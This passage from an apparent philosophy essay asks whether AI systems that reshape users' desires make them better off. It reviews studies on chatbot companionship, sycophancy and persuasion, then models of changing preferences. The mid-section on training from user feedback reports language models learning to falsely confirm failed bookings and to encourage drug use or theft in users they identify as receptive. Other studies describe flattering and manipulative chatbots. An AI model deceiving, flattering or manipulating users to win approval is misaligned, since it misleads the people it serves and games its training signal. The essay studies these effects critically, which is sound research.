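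On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when almost every feature favoured one patient, and less consistent when some features favoured each patient. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). Some people seemed to simplify as they went on, relying increasingly on the feature they cared about most, while others kept shifting weight from one feature to another.

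It's hard to say how much of this was real moral change. Someone who comes to rely on one feature may have worked out what she thinks, or she may just be tired, and Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which. Some of the inconsistency can't be drift over days, because each pair appeared twice in the same sitting. The choices were also hypothetical and concerned strangers, so they are weak evidence of what the participants wanted for themselves. A settled desire, like Mara's to write a novel, may well be steadier. Still, if up to a fifth of answers can change when nobody is trying to change them, we can learn little from a before-and-after comparison of one user's answers.

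Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose 15 in every 100 people change their answer to some question over a month, and 20 in every 100 do so if they also use a chatbot. If a researcher assigned people to the two groups at random, she can attribute the extra five to the chatbot, but she can't tell which of the 20 they are. A trial can therefore show that a system changes its users on average, but it doesn't give us the baseline for Mara that we would need to judge whether an assistant has made her better off.

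Measuring a preference may also change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in psychology and economics suggesting that people often form preferences when asked instead of recalling them. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. After choosing between two things, they often come to value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. So a participant who reports every week how much she wants an AI companion may end up wanting one partly because researchers keep asking. Comparing her group with a control group still works if both groups answer the same questions and the questions affect them alike.

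### Whether training on approval teaches systems to influence people

Russell inferred that algorithms learn to change users mainly from the algorithms' objective. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea by experiment, repeatedly adjusting a small, already safety-trained language model so that its answers would earn more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down. Language models also played the users, who wanted to talk through a personal problem, book a trip, get advice on a risky action or discuss politics.

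Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When the booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to discourage them from taking the trip. When users wanted to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them. The researchers then changed the set-up so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding more safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, and using another model to filter the training conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

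These results show what the training rewards, but not what happens to people's desires. The simulated users who asked about drugs wanted them from the start, so the model exploited an existing desire. The travellers ended up with a false belief. Users who were unsure about trying something harmful didn't hear about the drawbacks, which also concerns belief. Williams and colleagues also admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the risky-action cases, where the simulated users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the assistant well.

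*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) continues this line of work with language models that compete for audiences. El and Zou think results from simulated users may carry over to real ones, and cite research in which language models reproduced aspects of human thinking. But even an accurate simulation of what people approve of would not show whether their desires had changed.

More recent work shows that real people give the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had to simulate. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one that flattered them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the one that flattered them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026)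 examined feedback from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The researchers also tested a model of the kind that developers use to score answers during training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

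Training on approval therefore probably pushes chatbots towards flattering users and letting users defer to them. None of these studies both follows a system as it learns from real users and measures what those users want before and after, which would be necessary to confirm Russell's suspicion.

How manipulative a system's answers look is also an unreliable measure of its influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counted manipulative cues in a model's answers about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of answers when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards such tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when the steering wasn't explicit. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, but they were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Attacks on other people, and attempts to make users doubt their surroundings,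 were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, but they suggest that crude manipulation may often fail.

### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

The best evidence of a changed desire comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They start from psychologists' distinction between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can pursue a thing more while enjoying it less.

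The researchers altered the internal workings of a language model to make it warmer or colder by varying degrees. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Roughly half the conversations were about personal matters and the rest were about politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

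In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Signs of wanting grew, however. Participants reported more sadness at the end of their conversations as the weeks went by, and the increase was steeper with warmer versions. At the end of the month, users of warm versions scored 5.83 points higher than users of cold ones on their wish to seek AI companionship in future, after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. This effect is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). Talking about personal matters raised the same wish by 7.50 points compared with talking about politics. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

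Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed. About 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warm versions led to roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats had hardly any effect on any outcome. When the researchers offered participants the chance to spend time saying goodbye to their chatbot, 44 per cent accepted, but on average users of warm versions were no more likely to accept than users of cold ones. This last result deserves some weight because the goodbye was the trial's only test of attachment based on what people did rather than what they said.

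The trial comes closer than any other study to showing a changed intrinsic desire, because random assignment rules out the explanation that people who wanted companionship chose the warmer chatbot. But participants' beliefs also changed. Users of warm versions placed their chatbot 14.48 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and they became somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious. Someone who takes a chatbot for a friend may want its company because she has always wanted friends. In that case, the trial changed only her belief about what would satisfy a desire she already had.

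Part of the gap could also come from cold chatbots putting people off, since the comparison is between warm and cold versions. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, so some of them may already have wanted AI companionship. The researchers measured the wish for future companionship when the four weeks ended, so we don't know whether it outlasted the daily conversations.

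If the new desire is real, it resembles the one in Parfit's drug case. A hedonist will think the user is getting less out of the chatbot each week. On the simple scoring rule, her growing desire raises her score while the company supplies the chatbot and lowers it if the company withdraws it. A desire theorist could avoid this result by denying that a bare urge is the kind of desire that counts, as Heathwood does when he distinguishes merely wanting something from being attracted to it.

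### Flattery and dependence

Studies of flattering chatbots mostly find changes in belief. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery is. They used posts from an internet forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and found that responses from 11 leading models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. They then had 800 people spend eight rounds discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and were more willing to use it again.

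A person who becomes convinced that she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, even if she wants the friendship as much as before. The drop in willingness to make amends therefore doesn't show that she cares less about her friend. The participants also answered everything in one sitting, so the effects could have worn off by the next day.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. On average, participants still leaned towards friends and family for advice, but this lead was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life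 social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 (*d* = 0.20), though they spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

Most of the shift in where people would go for advice seems to reflect a new way of satisfying a desire they already had, which was to be understood. Participants felt that the flattering chatbot understood them, and in the researchers' statistical analysis this feeling accounted for 59 per cent of the shift.

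The fall in social satisfaction is harder to classify. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If that's right, flattery made people's desires harder to satisfy, which is the opposite of what the reshaping assistant did to Mara. An AI system can therefore change desires without moving them towards what it supplies. But participants reported how satisfied they felt, and on the desire theory this is different from getting what they wanted.

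Another trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is difficult to use because later papers disagree about its results. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that Fang and colleagues ran the trial for four weeks and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, although people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) says the trial showed that the type of conversation and the use of voice or text influenced dependence. If the assigned conditions had no effect, only the link with heavy use remains, and that could be because lonely people use chatbots more.

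Surveys of people who already use AI companions have the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 users of social chatbots. Those who had used them more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95), but those who had confided in them more were not. Continued use could reflect habit or a growing desire, but it could equally reflect a desire that was strong from the start.

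### Persuasion and donations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer. In their first three experiments, participants rated a political statement, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions more than any of the human groups did. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

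In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people talked to an AI system, to a professional fundraiser, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, AI's effect on political opinions among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The people from the donation experiment made a new decision about donating roughly four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on it.

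AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, this fell to about 12, and they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which suggests that the conversations mainly changed people's beliefs. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI system to explain what individual gifts achieve. Someone who gives after hearing this probably already cared about children and now has a reason, good or bad, to think her money will help them.

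These experiments show changes in beliefs and behaviour, and a small effect on opinions that lasted for months, but they don't show a new intrinsic desire. If people had come to care more about the charity's work for its own sake, we would expect them to still give more a few months later, although the follow-up could have missed a small effect. Participants had only one conversation each on a given occasion, and Kirk and colleagues also found no lasting effect from a single conversation, but months of daily use might have a larger effect.

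### Evidence from systems in ordinary use

People in trials talk to chatbots because researchers pay them to, so studies of ordinary use are also useful. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter in February 2023, when its algorithm ranked tweets by predicting which ones a user would engage with. For each of 806 users, they collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

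The tweets the algorithm selected contained 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. They also left users feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Yet users didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked when the researchers asked whether they wanted to see more like them.

This looks like exploitation, because people react to angry tweets and an algorithm that predicts reactions supplies more of them. The study doesn't show that anyone came to want anger. It wasn't designed to find out, since users judged one set of tweets and the researchers didn't track their desires over time. It shows that what people engage with can differ from what they say they want, which supports the objection about evidence. What people say isn't fully reliable either, since some will claim to want calmer news than they do.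 When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen more tweets that agreed with their own side.

Milli and colleagues also describe how later studies challenged the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme videos. These studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions. This suggests that many of them already wanted the material, and it weakens Russell's suggestion that recommendation algorithms make people's politics more extreme, at least for YouTube.

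Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, or lead her to hand over her moral judgements or decisions that ought to reflect her values. They used Claude models to classify the conversations, after checking a sample of the classifications against human judgements.

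Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe risk of false belief, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Chatbots created the risk of false belief mostly by agreeing with users' existing beliefs, such as that someone was persecuting them, and less often by inventing things. Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

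Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In another 0.018 per cent, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and later saying it wasn't really them. They found no cases in which a user's value judgements had become distorted.

We shouldn't take much comfort from that zero. The researchers could see only single conversations, and regret was one of their main signs of harm. A user who regrets sending the chatbot's message does so because she still has her original values. If her values had changed along with her actions, she would have nothing to regret. Searching for regret therefore finds influence that people notice and resent, but tends to miss the kind that critics of preference utilitarianism have in mind. Sharma and colleagues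 describe their figures as likely lower bounds.

### What a decisive study would measure

A study to settle whether a chatbot changes intrinsic desires could build on Kirk and colleagues' trial. Researchers would randomly assign people to use a chatbot as sold, a plainer version, or no chatbot for many months. They would ask participants about their other desires as well as their wish for AI companionship. Mara's score rose partly because she stopped caring about her novel and her friends, and researchers who asked only about the chatbot couldn't detect that kind of loss.

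The researchers would also have to separate what participants want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. They could ask participants whether they would still want the chatbot if a friend offered the same comfort, and explain how its maker trained it to please. A desire that disappears at this point probably depended on a false belief or served some other desire. Choices that require participants to give up time or money would help to check their answers. The researchers could also repeat some questions within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, to estimate how much answers vary by chance. Questioning some participants only at the end would show whether the earlier questions themselves had an effect.

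Most importantly, the researchers would take the chatbot away and measure again months later. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much an impressive early effect can shrink. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to judge chatbots by delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. They cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. Regret would be one useful measure among several, but it can't reveal a change the person has come to endorse.

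Such a study would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, which is about what Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks. An effect half that size requires about 1,570 per group, and more if many people drop out. It would also be unethical to try to weaken participants' attachment to their friends just to see whether it can be done. But technology companies already compare versions of their products on randomly chosen users. Milli and colleagues mention experiments at Twitter which showed that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. A company that runs such tests could also ask users what they care about, and ask again after a year.

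Suppose people with the chatbot cared less about their friends than people without it, and the difference persisted after they lost access and learned how the system worked. That would be strong evidence that the chatbot had changed an intrinsic desire. A preference utilitarian would still have to decide whether to judge their evenings by the desires they have now or by those they would have had without the chatbot.

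## Choosing which moment's desires to count

Mara's original desires favour evenings with her friends, by −4 to −12, and her reshaped desires favour the feed, by 8 to −10. The two comparisons use the same evenings and the same scoring rule, and differ only in the date of the desires. A desire theorist who thinks help was better for Mara might therefore try to derive that result from a rule about which moment's desires count. Desire theorists need such a rule anyway, because people's desires change over a lifetime even without AI.

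### Desires held at the time

The simplest rule is to judge each moment by the desires a person has at that moment. Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* examines a version called simple concurrentism, which holds that satisfying a desire benefits a person in proportion to the desire's strength at the time. The rule is attractive because it never implies that we benefit someone by giving her what she has stopped wanting. It may also explain why people sometimes feel nothing when they get what they longed for, since they may have lost the desire just before. But it favours the assistant that reshapes Mara's desires, because she wants the feed very strongly while she is watching it.

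Mariqueo-Russell's objection to the rule applies even without manipulation. An enraged driver may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than she ever wants to finish writing her book. Simple concurrentism then implies that shouting does her more good than finishing. It also implies that if her desire to finish dips just before she writes the last page, she gains much less than if she had finished a few moments earlier.

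A defender could answer that desires often feel stronger or weaker than they are. A smoker who gives in to a craving may want even more strongly to quit, and most of us want to keep our jobs without feeling anything about it from day to day. Mariqueo-Russell accepts the distinction between felt and real strength but thinks it only makes the problem rarer, since the real strength of a desire can fluctuate too.

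Heathwood handles fluctuating desires by treating each desire as lasting only an instant, so a rollercoaster ride satisfies a series of desires of different strengths. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this overvalues desires for processes and undervalues desires for outcomes. The objection applies to Mara even before anyone changes what she wants, because two hours of videos satisfy many momentary desires to watch, while years of writing satisfy her desire for a finished novel only at the end.

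Mariqueo-Russell proposes instead that a desire's weight should depend on its average strength and on how long the person holds it. Suppose Mara had held her original desires for 20 years when the assistant went to work, and suppose we multiply average strength by years, which is one simple way to combine them. Her desire to see her friends starts with a weight of 6 × 20 = 120, and her desire for the feed with 2 × 20 = 40. Each further year adds 1 to the weight for friends and 10 to the weight for the feed. The feed overtakes her friends after a little under nine years. (The novel goes unwritten either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

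Weighting desires by stability therefore protects Mara against a passing craving. It would also discount a desire for AI companionship that faded soon after the daily conversations stopped. But it doesn't protect her against a lasting change in what she wants, which is the kind critics worry about most.

### Earlier selves and later selves

Judging only by the desires Mara had beforehand gives the verdict critics want, but it is a poor general rule. A woman who wanted at twenty to live in a convent, and who now loves her husband and children, isn't worse off for having them.

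We could instead add up satisfaction over her whole lifetime. If we judge each period by the desires she has during it, reshaping still scores 12 points an evening higher. Alternatively, we could judge every period by all her desires, past and future, but then we have to decide how much weight to give each desire.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues survey philosophers' answers to this question and present a model of their own. In their summary, Parfit doubted that we can evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from some moment within it. Krister Bykvist thinks we should consider each person we might become and ask how she would evaluate the life she would then have. This is close to Parfit's repair in the *King Lear* case, and it again favours reshaping Mara. Carroll and colleagues note that Bykvist's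 approach relies on the judgement of later selves, which is questionable if someone has improperly influenced them.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the utility functions of a person's different selves. One way to apply this to Mara is to give her earlier self a weight of *w* and her later self 1 − *w*, and have both judge each kind of evening:

- Evenings with friends: −4*w* − 10(1 − *w*)
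- Evenings with the feed: −12*w* + 8(1 − *w*)

Friends win only if *w* is greater than 9/13, or about 69 per cent. With equal weights the feed wins by −2 to −7.

If we weight each self by how long it lasts, the self a system produces gets more weight the younger the person is when the system changes her, which seems backwards. Suppose we count from age 20 and Mara lives to 80. If the assistant changes her at 70, her earlier self gets 83 per cent of the weight and the rule favours friends, but if it changes her at 30, her earlier self gets only 17 per cent and the rule favours the feed.

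Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach is a significant step forward, but they raise two difficulties. A person who resets the weights at every decision may make plans that she later abandons. The weights are also hard to separate from the utilities, because someone's present horror at a future self may already express how little she thinks that self should count. For the critic of preference utilitarianism, a further problem is that although a large enough weight on the earlier Mara makes help come out better, we would need some reason other than the amount of satisfaction to choose that weight.

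### Satisfying desires or making satisfied desires

The political philosopher Brian Barry gave such a reason in 1989, in reply to Rawls's charge that utilitarians must be ready to abandon their attachments for greater satisfaction. Barry thought Rawls had misread the idea that satisfying desires is valuable. On the reading Barry found more plausible, it is good for people to get what they actually want, but there is no reason to give them more wants that they can satisfy. He compared this with the view in population ethics that we should make existing people happy but needn't create more happy people.

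Philosophers now call Barry's position the reactive view. On the opposing, proactive view, a person also benefits from acquiring new desires that she then satisfies. Preference utilitarians who simply add up satisfied desires are committed to the proactive view.

The reactive view fits the old idea that we are supposed to adjust our beliefs to the world, but act on our desires by adjusting the world to them. Someone who changes Mara's desires to match her evenings seems to have this backwards, like someone who tampers with the evidence to fit his theory. The philosopher Connie Rosati makes a related point that what is good for a person should fit her. Hypnosis or brain surgery may make her care about something new, but only by changing her to fit it.

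The proactive view also has some support. We seem to do a friend a favour when we introduce her to a hobby she comes to love. A newborn baby has hardly any desires about its future, yet it would lose a great deal by dying. A natural explanation is that it would miss out on all the satisfied desires it was going to have.

The reactive view's main difficulty is how to state it. Suppose a hypnotist makes Mara want an accordion. The hypnosis may not have done her any good, but now that she wants an accordion, her brother benefits her by buying one. He would have benefited her just as much if he had heard about the hypnotist's plan and ordered the accordion in advance. Her new desire must therefore count. But then her life contains one more satisfied desire than it would have without the hypnosis, so she seems to be better off because of it, which the reactive theorist wanted to deny.

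One solution is to ignore future desires. Then the claim that the brother's order will benefit her is false the day before the hypnosis and true the day after. Even worse, the rule implies that saving for a pension doesn't benefit a young person who doesn't yet care about old age.

Another solution is to judge every possible course of events by the desires the person actually has at some time in her life. If the hypnotist does go ahead, Mara's actual desires include a desire for an accordion. Getting one would then have been good for her even if he had left her alone, so the hypnosis itself adds nothing to her welfare. But this implies that she would have benefited from an accordion in a life in which she never wanted one.

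The version that comes closest makes wellbeing relative to the person evaluating it. A new desire doesn't count from the point of view of someone deciding whether to create it, but it counts from everyone else's. The hypnotist can't credit himself with a benefit, but the brother can. The drawback is that Mara no longer has a single level of wellbeing. The view also has an odd result, given that it began by deferring to her. She has no control over the hypnosis, so the desire counts from her point of view and she should welcome the hypnotist, even though he shouldn't think he is helping her.

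Designers of AI systems might accept this oddity, because under the relative version they should ignore any satisfaction from desires they create. But the relative version has a problem when a system can also remove desires. Whether Mara still wants to see her friends next year depends on what the designer does, and so does her future devotion to the feed. If next year's wish to see them is a new desire, as it would be on Heathwood's view that desires last only an instant, the designer should ignore it too. The relative version works only if we treat that wish as the same desire she has now.

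A reactive theorist could also drop the claim about wellbeing and say only that we have no reason to create satisfied desires, even when they make people better off. A preference utilitarian can't say this, because preference utilitarianism implies that we have a reason to create a new desire if it makes Mara better off and harms nobody.

### Counting only frustration

The philosopher Christoph Fehige avoids most of these problems by holding that a frustrated desire is bad for a person but a satisfied one is never good in itself, a view called antifrustrationism. He imagines painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. He thinks we haven't done her a favour. Singer compares this way of thinking to a ledger in which each new desire is a debit, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. The view explains both why the brother should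 buy the accordion and why the hypnotist has done Mara no good.

Under antifrustrationism, the reshaping assistant still produces the better outcome if we judge each outcome by the desires Mara has in it, with 2 units of frustrated desire rather than 10. This is so even though satisfying her enormous new appetite for the feed, which seemed to explain the assistant's success, now adds no value. The assistant gets this result by weakening her wish to write and to see her friends, and antifrustrationism gives no reason to object to that.

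Fehige could reply that Mara's old desires still count after she loses them. By her original desires, evenings on the feed frustrate 14 units (8 for the novel and 6 for her friends), while evenings with friends frustrate 10, so help is better. But help is still better if we count satisfactions too, so the right verdict comes from using her original desires, and ignoring satisfaction adds nothing. Counting lost desires also means that if a woman wanted at seven to be an astronaut and never became one, that desire counts as frustrated for the rest of her life.

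Antifrustrationism is also very pessimistic, as Fehige acknowledges. It implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a life with even one frustrated desire is worse. Few people who dislike the reshaping assistant will want to accept this, particularly since antifrustrationism doesn't rule out the reshaping.

### A model of changeable preferences

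Carroll, Russell and colleagues put the question of timing into the mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems, which usually starts with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function gives the step a number. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

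The ordinary model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a set of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and moods as well as her desires. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
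- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- *A*, the actions open to the system
- *T*, the probabilities of moving to each new state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>, the reward function that goes with each cognitive state θ

Any of the reward functions can evaluate any step, even one at which the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Mara's original reward function can evaluate the evenings she spends as a devotee of the feed.

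A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of *R*<sub>θ</sub>. If one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that the person could reach, the system can safely follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Mara's situation is normatively ambiguous because her original and reshaped desires favour different evenings.

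In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob values each step of exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, scoring each step by the desires Bob has at that step. Five steps of constant exposure then score −100 + 4 × 100 = +300. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system chooses exposure. Leaving him alone would have to score more than 60 points a step to change the result. The same five steps of exposure score −500 under Bob's natural reward function and +500 under his influenced one. The real-time total uses the natural function for the first step and the influenced one for the other four, so it mostly reflects the desires the system has given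 him.

A defender of real-time reward might say that −100 must be too small, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, Bob's objection should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his numbers too. Each Bob would keep increasing the size of his numbers to outweigh the other's, and the numbers would stop measuring how much either of them cared.

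They also construct a case in which maximizing the real-time objective goes against the preferences of both versions of a person. In her first state, she rates inaction 5 and influence 0. In her influenced state, she rates them 25 and 20, so she prefers inaction in both. Yet over five steps inaction earns 25, whereas a system that influences her for four steps and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, because it keeps her in a state in which she rates everything higher. If the ratings are comparable across the two states, a utilitarian might accept this result and say she is happier with everything. But the argument depends on that comparison, which a person's choices alone can't establish.

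### When influence always pays

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person develop differently than they would under a policy of doing nothing. This includes influence that is only a side effect of pursuing something else.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a simple kind of case with finitely many states and no chance events. The person starts with the reward function θ₀. A particular action, which the system can get into a position to take, changes it to θ₁, and nothing can change it back. Let *A*(π, *s*, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, in the long run, of following the policy π when the world is in state *s* and the person has reward function θ. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*₁ the state just after the influence. Suppose that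 for some policy π and some positive number ε,

*A*(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max *A*(π′, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences her.

In other words, if a changed person can be better satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be, changing her eventually produces more total satisfaction. The proof works because the loss from making the change is fixed, while the gain afterwards is more than ε per step and so grows without limit. In Mara's case, the reshaped life scores 8 an evening and the helped life −4. If changing her lost 600 points, the 12-point advantage would make up for it in 50 evenings. But if the assistant could instead get the novel written and leave time for her friends, for a score of 12 an evening, the condition would fail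 and the theorem would give no reason to expect reshaping.

The theorem applies to change whether or not it is harmful. A tutor who gets a bored pupil to love chemistry can meet its condition, just as the feed does. Bob's case doesn't quite meet the condition, because he goes back to normal when the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies.

The incentive in the theorem depends on planning far ahead, but Carroll and colleagues show that training systems to look only one step ahead doesn't reliably remove it. A short-sighted recommender may choose clickbait, which gets a click now and disillusions the user later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this, but a longer horizon also lets a system discover slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. Some systems also only seem short-sighted. If a company picks each video by its predicted effect on the length of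 the whole session, and keeps retraining the prediction model on the results, then under idealised conditions the system ends up behaving as though it had planned ahead from the start.

### Eight objectives

Judging each step by the desires held at that step is only one option. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, using Bob and several other examples. One example, adapted from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate that life.

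Bob starts in his natural state in the table, and Derek starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Desires that judge each step | What the system does with Bob | What it does with Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Influences him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial | Those he had at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
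| Natural shifts | Those he would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged | One set that the designer treats as correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
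| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The final-desires objective seems sensible if people grow wiser, but it ignores what they wanted at any earlier time, so the system is free to turn them into people who approve of what it did. Carroll and colleagues think that training on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, including what counts as a step. If a step is a whole answer rather than a single word, the same training looks more like the myopic objective.

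The obvious remedy is to count only people's initial desires, so that a system can't improve its score by changing what they want. Derek's case shows that the system may still change a person's desires. The surest way to satisfy his initial ambition is to make him a poet, but becoming one gives him new desires, by which every further step as a poet scores −10. His misery doesn't count, because he didn't have those desires at the start.

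Relying on initial desires can also lock a person in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he recovers, it will try to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its user's desires while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns, even though he would have come to question them himself. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone who is locked in may ask to stay as he is. An assistant that froze Mara's desires on the day she installed it would protect her friendships from the feed but would also resist any change of mind about the novel.

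The natural-shifts objective allows desires to change as they would have at baseline, so Mara could develop as she would have without the system. But a designer would have to know her baseline, and even a randomised trial gives only averages, not the baseline for one person. The objective also does not aim to help people develop better than they would have alone. And it would still send Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

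Requiring the system to leave people's development exactly as it would have been protects both Bob and Derek. But the rule also stops the tutor from interesting her pupil in chemistry, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves the system with nothing to do.

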